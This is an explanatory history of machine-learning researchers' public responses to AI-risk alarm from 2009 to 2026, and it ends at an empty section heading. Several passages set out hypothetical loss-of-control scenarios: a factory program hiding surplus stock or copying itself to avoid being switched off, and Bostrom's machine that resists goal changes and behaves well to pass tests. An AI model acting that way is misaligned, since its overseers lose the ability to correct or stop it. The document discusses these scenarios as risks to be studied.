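# How machine-learning researchers have responded to public alarm about AI, 2009 to 2026

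## The people and the dispute

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system learns how to behave from data instead of following rules that a programmer has written for every case. Nearly every AI product in wide use today depends on it, including chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since about 2009, journalists have regularly asked machine-learning researchers whether AI endangers humanity. Some have dismissed the idea as science fiction, some have warned of human extinction, and most have made no public statement. The dispute is partly about how capable these systems will become and whether people could stop one that went wrong, and partly about publicity and what a responsible scientist should tell a worried public.

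### Machine learning and the people who do it

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) explained how game-playing programs learn, including a checkers program that IBM developed in the 1950s. The simplest game-playing program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as the pieces it would win or lose, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and plays the highest-scoring move. A learning program also periodically reviews its past games and changes the weights to those that best separate wins from losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat the person who had written it.

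Current systems adjust billions of weights, while the checkers program adjusted a few. The designers still choose the data and how behaviour is scored, and an automatic procedure finds behaviour that scores well. Nobody programs that behaviour directly, so it can surprise the people who built the system.

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at yearly peer-reviewed conferences. Survey organisers have sampled researchers who publish at two of the largest, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for AI as a whole, convened a panel on AI's long-term future in 2009. Machine-learning researchers do not need a licence, and no person or organisation has authority to speak for them.

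Many machine-learning researchers move between universities and companies, or work for both at once. AI researchers have long done this. In *The New York Review of Books*, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduced Edward Feigenbaum as a Stanford professor who had also co-founded two companies selling AI software. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records Roger Schank of Yale, who had just started a company himself, complaining at AAAI's 1984 meeting that science had become the least appealing job on the market. More recently, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, worked for Google until 2023. A researcher who comments on the dangers of AI may therefore have an employer that wants the public calm, or that profits from the impression that its product is immensely powerful.

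"AI researcher" is the broadest label in news stories. It includes people who work on logic, planning or robotics and may never train a system on data. A machine-learning researcher publishes research on systems that learn from data, in a university or a company. An AI safety researcher works on keeping AI systems from causing harm their makers did not intend, although some people use the term only for work on catastrophic harm. Many safety researchers publish in machine learning, while others are philosophers or policy analysts. People in AI ethics study harms from systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation, and some are also machine-learning researchers.

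The boundaries of the field have never been firm. At the 1984 meeting, an employee of a large corporation mentioned its "small AI group" of four, and Schank replied that he would be more comfortable if the man called them smart programmers working on hard problems. Vassilis Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and found that their main point of agreement was that they disagreed about what AI is. Headlines about what "AI researchers" believe therefore depend a good deal on who is counted as one.

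### One failure at two sizes

Wiener also gave an example that fits most of the later argument. In it, the owner of a bottle factory puts a program in charge and scores it on the number of bottles it makes. By the time the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, the unsalable stock may have bankrupted the business. This can happen without any malfunction or ill intent, because the score left out something the owner cared about.

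Researchers use the word "accident" for unintended harm from an AI system that people have specified, trained or deployed badly. A 2016 research paper defined the word more formally. Conscious Entities' *Rules for robots* (2016), a blog post on that paper, describes an office robot that knocks over vases because it can clean faster that way. Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with an AI system. If a competitor broke into a factory's program and had it wreck the furnaces, that would be misuse. Using drug-discovery software to design chemical weapons would also be misuse. That danger appears in a 2023 list by the Center for AI Safety, which Nerlich (2023) reproduced in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*.

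Suppose the program also handles the company's money, suppliers and computers, and plans much better than the owner. Because a factory that is switched off makes no bottles, a program good enough at raising its score might find ways to keep running, for instance by concealing the surplus or copying itself to machines the owner cannot reach. This would be loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It could happen without any hatred of people, and the physicist Stephen Hawking made the same point in a remark that Nerlich found in the British press, which located the danger in competence rather than malice.

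Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. The bottle program would pose such a risk only if it could take resources that people everywhere need and nobody could stop it. Many who think this possible are imagining a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. But Nigel Shadbolt, a British computer scientist, observed in 2015 that even quite stupid programs could be an existential risk if enough of them ran at once, and pointed to Ebola and HIV, which wreak havoc without reflecting on anything.

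Few researchers would deny that the small failure happens. They disagree more about whether it grows into the large one. Those who expect engineers to catch bad scores early, as they catch other faults, can take accidents very seriously and still think talk of extinction absurd. Others expect a system to outgrow its operators' ability to check it, and they will see the bankrupt bottle-maker as an early warning that did relatively little harm.

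### Warnings before 2009

The idea that machines might take control came to computer science from its own researchers, not from journalists or film-makers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, includes a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people and at some stage take control. Norbert Wiener went further and considered it a duty to warn the public. In a passage from his memoirs reprinted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he described deciding to move from the greatest secrecy about the new technology to the greatest publicity.

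In 1960, Wiener thought the public was too calm about machines. People assumed that a machine could produce only what its makers had put into it, and so that they could always step in. Wiener objected that machines can act too fast for this, since an off switch is useless if the operator does not know in time that it is needed. He compared the operator to a patient with healthy muscles whose nerves do not report where the limbs are. His gravest example was a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "on points" at the cost of national survival.

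Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and that its output follows from what people have put into it. This may be the first time a machine-learning researcher answered a public warning about AI, and people still make both arguments.

The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway improvement. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, starts from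 Good's definition.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) was not exactly an alarm, since it opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. People who quote the paper often omit Good's proviso, which Gizmodo included, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it. In an extract on the quotation site organism.earth, Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, but none did. He was closer with his guess that it would use vast artificial neural circuitry, the approach behind today's leading systems.

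Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, had a different objection. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* was about what people should refuse to hand over to computers. According to Just Tech's piece of the same title, the book's central distinction is between deciding, which is calculation that a programmer can automate, and choosing, which takes judgment that draws on compassion and wisdom computers lack. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence, but argued that it would always be alien to human intelligence in some human affairs. He opposed computer psychotherapy because he feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects, and he expected governments to use speech recognition for eavesdropping. Most of these concerns are closer to what is now called AI ethics than to existential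 risk.

The dispute that followed resembled the recent one. John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", traced the book's positions to "new left" politics. Weizenbaum called this argument by political association, and said that some colleagues behaved irresponsibly when they spoke to lay audiences. McCarthy replied point by point within days in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), an AI researcher at MIT who signed as BEN praised McCarthy's review but thought the book's shrill accusations against the field obscured important concerns. Much of the argument was about tone and motive, which left less room for the question of what computers should do.

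By 1994 researchers could write programs that had this problem. Weld and Etzioni (1994) took the title of *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They gave an example similar to the bottle factory, but on one computer. A hypothetical software agent, told to bring disk use below 90 per cent, does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

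Their remedy was a constraint they named "dont-disturb". The user states a condition C, for example that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. A plan is safe if every instance of C that holds in the starting state W₀ also holds after each action, in the states W₁ to Wₙ. The agent need not repair old damage, but it may not add to it. When an action such as deleting a file would break the condition, the planning program looks for a way to prevent this, such as copying the file to tape first. If it finds none, it rejects the action, even if that means disobeying the user. A weaker constraint, "restore", requires the agent to tidy up afterwards, but direct orders override it.

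The method works only if the agent knows the state of its world completely, nothing else changes that world, and every action has a predictable effect. Someone must also think of the harm beforehand. The bottle-maker, for example, would have had to write a constraint about unsold stock. Weld and Etzioni conceded that they had raised more questions than they answered. They stressed the danger that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers could make them safe, rather than any danger of human extinction. They worked on planning, not learning, so they too fall outside a strict definition of machine-learning researcher.

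### Why the field distrusts dramatic claims

By then AI researchers had other reasons to worry about their reputation. In the mid-1970s and again around the start of the 1990s, funders had withdrawn after large promises went unmet. Researchers call these periods "AI winters". The 1984 panel met between the two, during a boom. Drew McDermott of Yale described deep unease among the more experienced researchers. In his worst case, which he thought unlikely, the American military's Strategic Computing Initiative would fail, Japan's rival Fifth Generation project would make no progress, start-ups would collapse, and everyone would hurriedly rename their research. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that disappointed customers would abandon the field and expected them to become better informed.

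Much of the worst case came true. According to the archived Wikipedia article *AI winter*, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, the Strategic Computing Initiative stopped new spending on AI in 1988, and the Japanese project's original goals quietly disappeared in the 1990s.

At the same panel, Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, told the researchers that exaggerated expectations came with exaggerated fears that were just as strong. He used the term "Frankenstein Anxiety" for the fear of becoming superfluous and losing one's job. He advised the researchers to take a position on such matters before reporters asked, as physicists had on arms control. Schank thought the press was irrelevant and that researchers should worry instead about disappointing big business, which had influence with the government.

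This history helps explain why a prediction of doom can sound to an AI researcher like an advertisement. Both include the claim that machines are about to become enormously capable, and the field has suffered for making that claim before. The specialists Galanos interviewed between 2017 and 2019 said that hype could harm their work because people might expect, or fear, more than they could deliver. Despite this wariness, many admitted to exaggerating slightly to win funds. Galanos doubts the account of AI's history as a series of summers and winters, since AI is a bundle of techniques and many of them kept developing through the winters.

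Researchers who joined the field after about 2012 have known mostly growth, but some of them seem to have absorbed the memory of earlier downturns. The roboticist Eric Jang, in *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019), reprinted parts of the 1984 transcript because they still described the feelings of many AI researchers. A given warning may still be right, even if several false claims have taught researchers to distrust big ones.

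Finding out what researchers think, and what effect their words have, takes several kinds of evidence. Public statements show what prominent people were willing to endorse, but little about colleagues who kept quiet. Counts of published papers show what researchers worked on, though a researcher may worry about catastrophe and publish on something else. Surveys reach the quieter majority but are subject to two errors: non-response bias, when people who answer hold different opinions from those who don't, and framing effects, when the wording of a question changes the answers. Interviews can bring out the reasons behind an opinion, but only for small groups. An analysis of news stories can establish whom journalists quoted, which is a poor guide to what the field believes. Measuring how coverage affects its audience requires experiments that show different messages to randomly chosen groups,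 and these mostly capture first reactions rather than settled views.

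## Public statements, 2009 to 2016: researchers answer futurists and headlines

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, convened a panel of prominent AI researchers to consider where their work might lead. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he said the field would sooner or later have to make some sort of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, was one of the best known of these technologists. He looked forward to a "singularity", when machines become smarter than people and change becomes too fast to follow. Horvitz likened the appeal of such ideas to that of the Rapture.

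According to AAAI, the panel had 25 members, with Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University as chairs. Several members appear repeatedly in later news stories, including Andrew Ng, then at Stanford; Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University; and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington, who had co-written the 1994 paper on software agents that delete files. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, on the California coast.

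They split the subject among three subgroups. The subgroup on "pace, concerns, control" reviewed the fears of the public, novelists and futurists. The subgroup on shorter-term challenges looked at privacy, systems that could explain their reasoning, how a machine should hand control back to a person, and misuse, such as malware that studies its victims for a long time before it acts. The third subgroup covered ethical and legal questions, including who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and how machines that display feelings they do not have affect the people who deal with them.

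The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) described overall scepticism among panel members about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. Members still saw value in research on verifying what complex systems will do, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study its likelihood. The subgroup on concerns suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to nearer-term problems.

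The chairs gave no probabilities and little of the reasoning behind the scepticism, which probably came partly from experience. They wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace of the field's progress somewhat disappointing.

David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on concerns, disagreed with the panel's overall view and expected a singularity. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recorded his views in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester would not commit to a date, but he thought it could happen in the next couple of decades and was certain to happen eventually. He expected people to notice first that they could converse easily with computers, through automated help systems that really helped. Later would come the "AI chain reaction", much like Good's intelligence explosion. Fortnow disagreed, believing that people think in ways computers never can. Conversational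 computers arrived within about fourteen years, so McAllester's prediction on that point was better than those of most of the field.

The New York Times published its story, based on interviews, on 25 July 2009, a few weeks before the interim report. After a few lines on robots, computer viruses and drones, it described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed" and debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. The interim report contains no proposal to limit research, and its tone is reassuring. Further down, the newspaper also reported that the researchers generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences, and it gave more space to criminals, lost jobs and machines that simulate empathy. Fortnow thought the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story".

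The two accounts also differ on the choice of Asilomar. Biologists had met there in 1975, after halting certain experiments, and their conference led to guidelines for genetic engineering. The newspaper presented the choice as a deliberate reference to that conference and suggested that the AI meeting might be just as pivotal. Horvitz and Selman acknowledged the symbolism but wrote that it extended only to the general idea of scientists' social responsibility, since the biologists had faced an urgent problem. They had picked the site mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting".

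Still, some of the concern came from the researchers themselves. AAAI had asked the panel to consider guidelines for research, and Horvitz told the newspaper that the panel wanted to steer research away from technological catastrophe. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, came away wanting to speak out more, particularly about the vast amounts of data collected on people's personal lives.

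### The warnings of 2014

Five years later the warnings came from more famous people. In May 2014, in The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, four scientists used a new Hollywood film to argue that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, was an AI researcher who had co-written the field's standard textbook. They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does, and that an intelligence explosion of the kind Good had proposed was possible. They wrote that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They compared its development to an alien civilisation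 announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. People would not simply tell the aliens to call on arrival, they argued, but were responding to AI in roughly that way, since little serious research on the risks existed outside a few non-profit institutes.

That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which gave the most detailed argument for the fear. He argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, so it need not share human values. Whatever its goal, it would usually benefit from staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing anyone from changing that goal. A machine with a badly chosen goal might therefore resist correction. It might also behave well while it was weak, because doing so would serve its goal, and so pass its builders' tests. Bostrom did not claim that such a machine was imminent.

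Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he compared developing it to summoning a demon. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, thought this alarmist and on 19 November invited him to dinner with two of the company's leading AI researchers. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reported that they failed to change his mind. One of the two researchers was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led Facebook's AI laboratory. A few weeks later Musk asked LeCun by phone for names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

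In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". This remark was the most widely reported, and reporters went looking for specialists to comment on it. In *Artificial intelligence*, a story for the news agency AFP, Ingham and Mollard (2014) found them divided. Bostrom and an anthropologist took Hawking's side, but most of the computer scientists did not. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI specialist in Paris, said that Hawking had no evidence that technology would develop separately from people, and Tony Cohn of Leeds University did not expect full AI in his lifetime. Russell, an AI researcher, had been one of the first to sound the alarm, so the story's split between AI researchers and outsiders is a little misleading. However, neither Hawking nor Musk was an AI researcher, and Galanos later studied how commentators like them became authorities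 on the subject.

### How researchers replied

LeCun had given his view earlier, in an interview with Piatetsky (2014) on 20 February 2014, *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*. He was sure that machines would eventually rival people in intelligence, but he compared research to driving in thick fog. After a breakthrough, he said, researchers feel they are on a motorway, when they may be in a car park with a brick wall at the far end. He listed earlier techniques that had set off unbounded optimism and then a backlash, and said that his own speciality, deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, might follow the same pattern.

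LeCun also had a mathematical objection to the singularity, which a simple model can illustrate. Let *I* be a machine's ability and *k* a constant. If ability grows in proportion to itself, so that d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, the curve is exponential, which is steep but always finite. A literal singularity needs faster growth, such as d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², where ability becomes infinite at time 1/(*kI*₀) from a starting level *I*₀. If friction slows progress as ability nears a ceiling *L*, so that d*I*/d*t* = *kI*(1 − *I*/*L*), the curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that looks exponential at first and then flattens. LeCun complained that futurists leave out the friction, and that people on the early part of a sigmoid feel as if they were on an exponential. This is a good reason to doubt infinite growth but a weaker reason for calm, because nobody knows where the ceiling is, and one far above human ability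 would leave Bostrom's problem intact.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was blunter. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), a reprint of his essay from that November, he called worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering" and told readers to relax. He thought the Roomba was perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world, since it avoids stairs and circles over dirty patches, but it cannot tell a person from any other obstacle and does not know that houses exist. Deep learning could label a picture of a cat without grasping that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it gave a machine no goals. Brooks argued that more computing power alone would not fix this. As a comparison, he noted that aircraft had flown for over a century before researchers worked out how to land one on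 a branch, which took new mathematics. He thought that with spectacular luck, machines might have the "intentionality of a lizard" in 30 years. A malevolent AI would need direct understanding of the world, dexterous hands or other tools, and deep understanding of people, which he thought would most likely take centuries.

Brooks also cited a study of 95 forecasts of human-level AI, which found that experts had done no better than amateurs and that both tended to predict a date 15 to 25 years away. He concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive. That conclusion undercuts a forecast of "centuries" as much as forecasts that AI will arrive soon. Current chatbots can compare cats, dogs and salamanders and reason about what would follow if a fact were false. They came largely from scaling up deep learning. His lizard forecast is harder to assess because he offered no test of intentionality.

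Other replies dealt with machines' motives. *TIme to Talk Intelligently About AI*, a December 2014 post on the blog The Dragon's Tales, reproduces an article by Etzioni, who by then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. He wrote that the dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy", because it assumes that a smart computer will form its own goals and have its own will. This is a persuasive answer to films about robot uprisings, but Bostrom's machine is dangerous while pursuing the goal that people gave it, like the program in Wiener's bottle factory. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on how much freedom people give such systems to act, which in 2014 researchers could mostly only guess.

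MIRI discussed this mismatch in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (January 2015). The institute praised Brooks for dispelling myths about the state of the art, but complained that the exchange had become about what people associate with the word "AI", with little debate about Bostrom's claims. People who thought of films saw mad scientists, while those who worked on edge-detection software saw naive technophobes.

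Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted line. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from late February 2015, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Overcrowding there might be a terrible problem in hundreds of years, he said, but he couldn't see how to do anything useful about it now. He was more worried about AI's effect on jobs. Asked about the next 40 years, Ng did not say yes or no, as the interviewer noticed, but said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He pointed out that translation programs had processed nearly all the parallel Chinese and English text in the world and were still far worse than human translators who had seen a fraction of it.

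In September he gave a more technical reason. Nearly all the successful systems used supervised learning, in which people supply pairs of inputs and correct outputs and the program learns to map one to the other. Fortune (2015) quoted him calling this "such a narrow form of learning" that the talk of superintelligence was overblown. Researchers had yet to find good methods for unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data without labelled answers. They overcame that obstacle sooner than his talk of centuries might suggest. Today's chatbots are first trained to predict the next word in huge quantities of unlabelled text, a method that also made machine translation far better.

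The Mars comparison assumes that the problem would grow slowly and in plain sight, so people could wait, while the alien comparison assumes that it would arrive whether or not anyone was ready. The right response depends on how much warning there will be, how long preparation would take, and whether research on systems nobody has built yet would be useful. Ng's strongest point was about the usefulness of such early research, and it did not really depend on his dates.

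Some researchers objected mainly to the alarm itself. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, published by Popular Science in March 2015, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, another pioneer of deep learning, said people in his field worried that fear-mongering could confuse the public, put off investors and students, and lead "crazy people" who believed the claims to attack researchers. These harms are plausible, but they have no bearing on whether the claims were true.

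The sceptics held different positions. In a comment on V_V's *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (2016), a reader who signed as Vika pointed out that Ng thought human-level AI absurdly distant, whereas LeCun and Bengio thought it far off but approved of people studying long-term safety. Not everyone in the industry shared Ng's calm. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the British AI company DeepMind, had made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

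### The open letter of January 2015

During these exchanges, the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with risks to humanity's survival, held a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, the institute organised it with the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid for it. About 70 researchers attended over three days from 2 January 2015. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that the organisers invited no journalists and would not release a full list of participants, because they wanted people to speak candidly.

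On 11 January the institute published an open letter. The signatories said that AI was progressing steadily, that its potential benefits were huge, and that it was worth studying how to reap them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommended research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The letter did not mention superintelligence or extinction, and it contained no pledge or call for restrictions. A longer attached document listed research topics and included a section on losing control of very capable systems.

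The text was mild enough to be signed by people who disagreed about much else. The signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Russell, as well as LeCun, Bengio, Etzioni, Dietterich, Horvitz and Geoffrey Hinton. Ng is not among the prominent names. Etzioni had just published an article explaining why he was not afraid of AI, so his signature can hardly be read as a warning of catastrophe.

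Several news organisations still treated the letter as one. Statt's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), on the technology site CNET, opened with a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave humanity, though it put this decades away. The BBC's headline was *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, but nobody had made such a pledge. The story below it was more accurate, but it named Hawking and Musk first and closed with Hawking's December remarks about the end of the human race. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015) described the letter as a deal to stop AI from ending humanity, under a picture of the Terminator. Other reporters avoided this framing. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) mentioned loss of control as one concern, alongside autonomous weapons and liability for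 driverless cars.

Popular Science interviewed two people involved in the letter and accused other journalists of lying to their readers. Selman, who had attended the conference and worked on both documents, said the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer-term problems, such as a mortgage company's software illegally searching an applicant's data. He called superintelligence "one angle that you could worry about", but not a big worry for people like him, and thought a few researchers should try to define the problem. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed by the coverage and said the organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines.

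On 15 January, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The magazine then had to publish a correction, in which the writer admitted to having underplayed the institute's interest in immediate action on superintelligence. There had been earlier signs of this interest. Tegmark, the letter's contact person, had co-written the May article, which named the institute as one of the few places taking the danger seriously. The institute's own announcement, Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), listed the BBC and CNET among its sample coverage without objecting to either.

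The alarming headlines misdescribed the letter but were closer to what some of its organisers feared. The organisers had written a text that both worried and unworried researchers could sign. This brought the subject respectable support, but it also made the signatures nearly useless as evidence of what any signatory believed about catastrophe.

Selman's position is hard to classify from one quotation. In *Intelligence Explosion*, undated slides from about five years after the AAAI panel, he reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds since 2009 and that progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. His main reason was that machine perception had begun to work. For decades researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that relied on something else to supply the sights and sounds, and machines could now do so. He noted that this advance had surprised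 the field, where many had given up on neural networks. He also favoured building limits into AI systems or having separate AI modules watch over them. To Popular Science, though, he stressed the obstacles, and doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians because the barriers might be fundamental. That doubt has proved wrong, as AI systems now do professional programming and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians.

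### Dietterich and Horvitz, October 2015

The most careful reply of the period was *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), published in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine that many computer scientists read. Dietterich was then president of AAAI, and Horvitz was the former president who had convened its panel. They described five kinds of risk that deserved immediate, intensive work.

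The first risk was bugs. Programming errors in ordinary software had already cost lives, and researchers did not know how to guarantee that a system built by machine learning would behave properly, especially in situations nobody had foreseen. The second was cyberattacks, including a new kind in which an attacker tampers with the data a system learns from. The third, named after the Sorcerer's Apprentice and his enchanted broom, was that a system would follow orders too literally. For example, a self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles an hour. The fourth, shared autonomy, was that a machine would hand control to a person who had not been following events, as has happened to airline pilots taking over from an autopilot. The fifth was economic, because automation seemed partly responsible for wages lagging behind output.

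The third of these connects everyday engineering to the fears in the headlines. Dietterich and Horvitz observed that many stories of out-of-control superintelligence are variations on the apprentice's mistake of failing to instruct a system correctly. They wanted systems that work out what people intend, judge whether a request would seem normal to most people, and stop to ask for directions. A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out a research programme on accidents of this type.

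They doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, writing that it runs counter to what is known about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Computational complexity is the study of how much time and memory a problem requires as it grows. Suppose a planner must choose among *n* yes-or-no options and can find the best plan only by checking every combination. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more option in the same time, and one a thousand times faster only about ten more. If designing a better AI is like this, each generation of AI will find the next improvement much harder to make, and the process will stall. Selman similarly told Popular Science that newcomers underestimated the problem of scaling.

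This argument is incomplete, however, because complexity results usually concern exact answers and the hardest cases, while people and learning programs get by on good answers to typical cases. Nobody has shown that AI research is a problem where each step takes exponentially more effort. Dietterich and Horvitz noted that no one had done formal work to explore the possibility in depth, and allowed that self-design might still produce significant jumps in competence. They added that a system with access to financial markets, weapons or machines for synthesising molecules could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent.

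In 2009 the panel's subgroup on concerns had suggested reassuring the public. By contrast, Dietterich and Horvitz said that computer scientists must investigate every way in which people might lose control of AI, even if the risks seemed "very small and far in the future", and adopt safety practices if the risk proved significant. They also asked for two-way communication with the public. They still put the five nearer risks first, and still thought there had been surprisingly little progress toward general intelligence.

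### 2016: Go and the One Hundred Year Study

Three months later, on 27 January 2016, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion at the board game Go. Leading researchers had expected this to take another decade, according to Metz. LeCun had called such a machine unlikely two weeks before the announcement, some months after AlphaGo won the match.

Knight (2016) interviewed Bengio in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, which appeared two days after the announcement. Asked whether AI could start improving itself and escape control, Bengio answered that machine learning was a slow, painstaking process of absorbing millions of examples, and that systems improved only gradually and in very specialised ways. "Really, our machines are dumb," he said. He agreed that people should discuss the long-term consequences, but was more worried about lost jobs and about misuse,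 such as military applications and advertising clever enough to manipulate people.

Bengio also said he would consider a machine to understand language if someone could give it a paragraph, ask any question about it, and get a reasonable answer of the sort a person would give. He thought the field was still far from this. Chatbots roughly met that standard about seven years later. By 2025, AI systems had also passed the human baseline on several technical benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

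AlphaGo's progress had little effect on Ng's views. On 9 March 2016, the week AlphaGo began its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, Ng repeated the Mars comparison at a conference in San Francisco. Fortune (2016) reported that he did not object to a committee studying killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it."

The sceptics knew the technology well, but they underestimated the speed of progress in several areas where they had been specific, including Go, language, programming and mathematics. Many of their other statements were about the systems of the day, which could not have threatened anyone. Musk and Hawking foresaw faster progress in general but did not say which methods would produce it, so their record is hard to compare with the sceptics'. Faster progress also does not establish that loss of control will follow.

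In September 2016 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. Horvitz had started the project at Stanford in 2014 as a continuation of the AAAI panel, and Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026) describes it as a longitudinal study. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin led the report's 17 authors, who included Brooks. Five of them, including Stone and Etzioni, had belonged to the AAAI panel. The group concentrated on eight parts of life in a typical North American city, such as transport, health care and policing, and found no reason to regard AI as an imminent threat to humankind. Etzioni supported a similar view that month with a small poll of AI researchers, which soon drew a rebuttal.

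The judgement that AI was not an imminent threat was sound for 2016. But the authors also doubted that superhuman robots were even possible, and thought that machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own were unlikely in the near future. Ten years on, companies sell AI agents that work for hours towards a goal, although a person normally sets it. Like the 2009 panel, the authors worried about public fear, but for a different reason. They thought that too much suspicion could slow AI's development or drive it underground, which would hinder efforts to make it safe.

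## Public statements, 2017 to 2026: the alarm comes from inside the field

Until 2022, most of the famous people who warned about AI were physicists, philosophers or entrepreneurs. The main exception was the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Within a few months in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both said they had underestimated the danger. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. LeCun disagreed with them, as did Andrew Ng and many researchers in AI ethics, but critics could no longer dismiss the alarm as coming from people who did not know the technology.

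### 2017 to 2022

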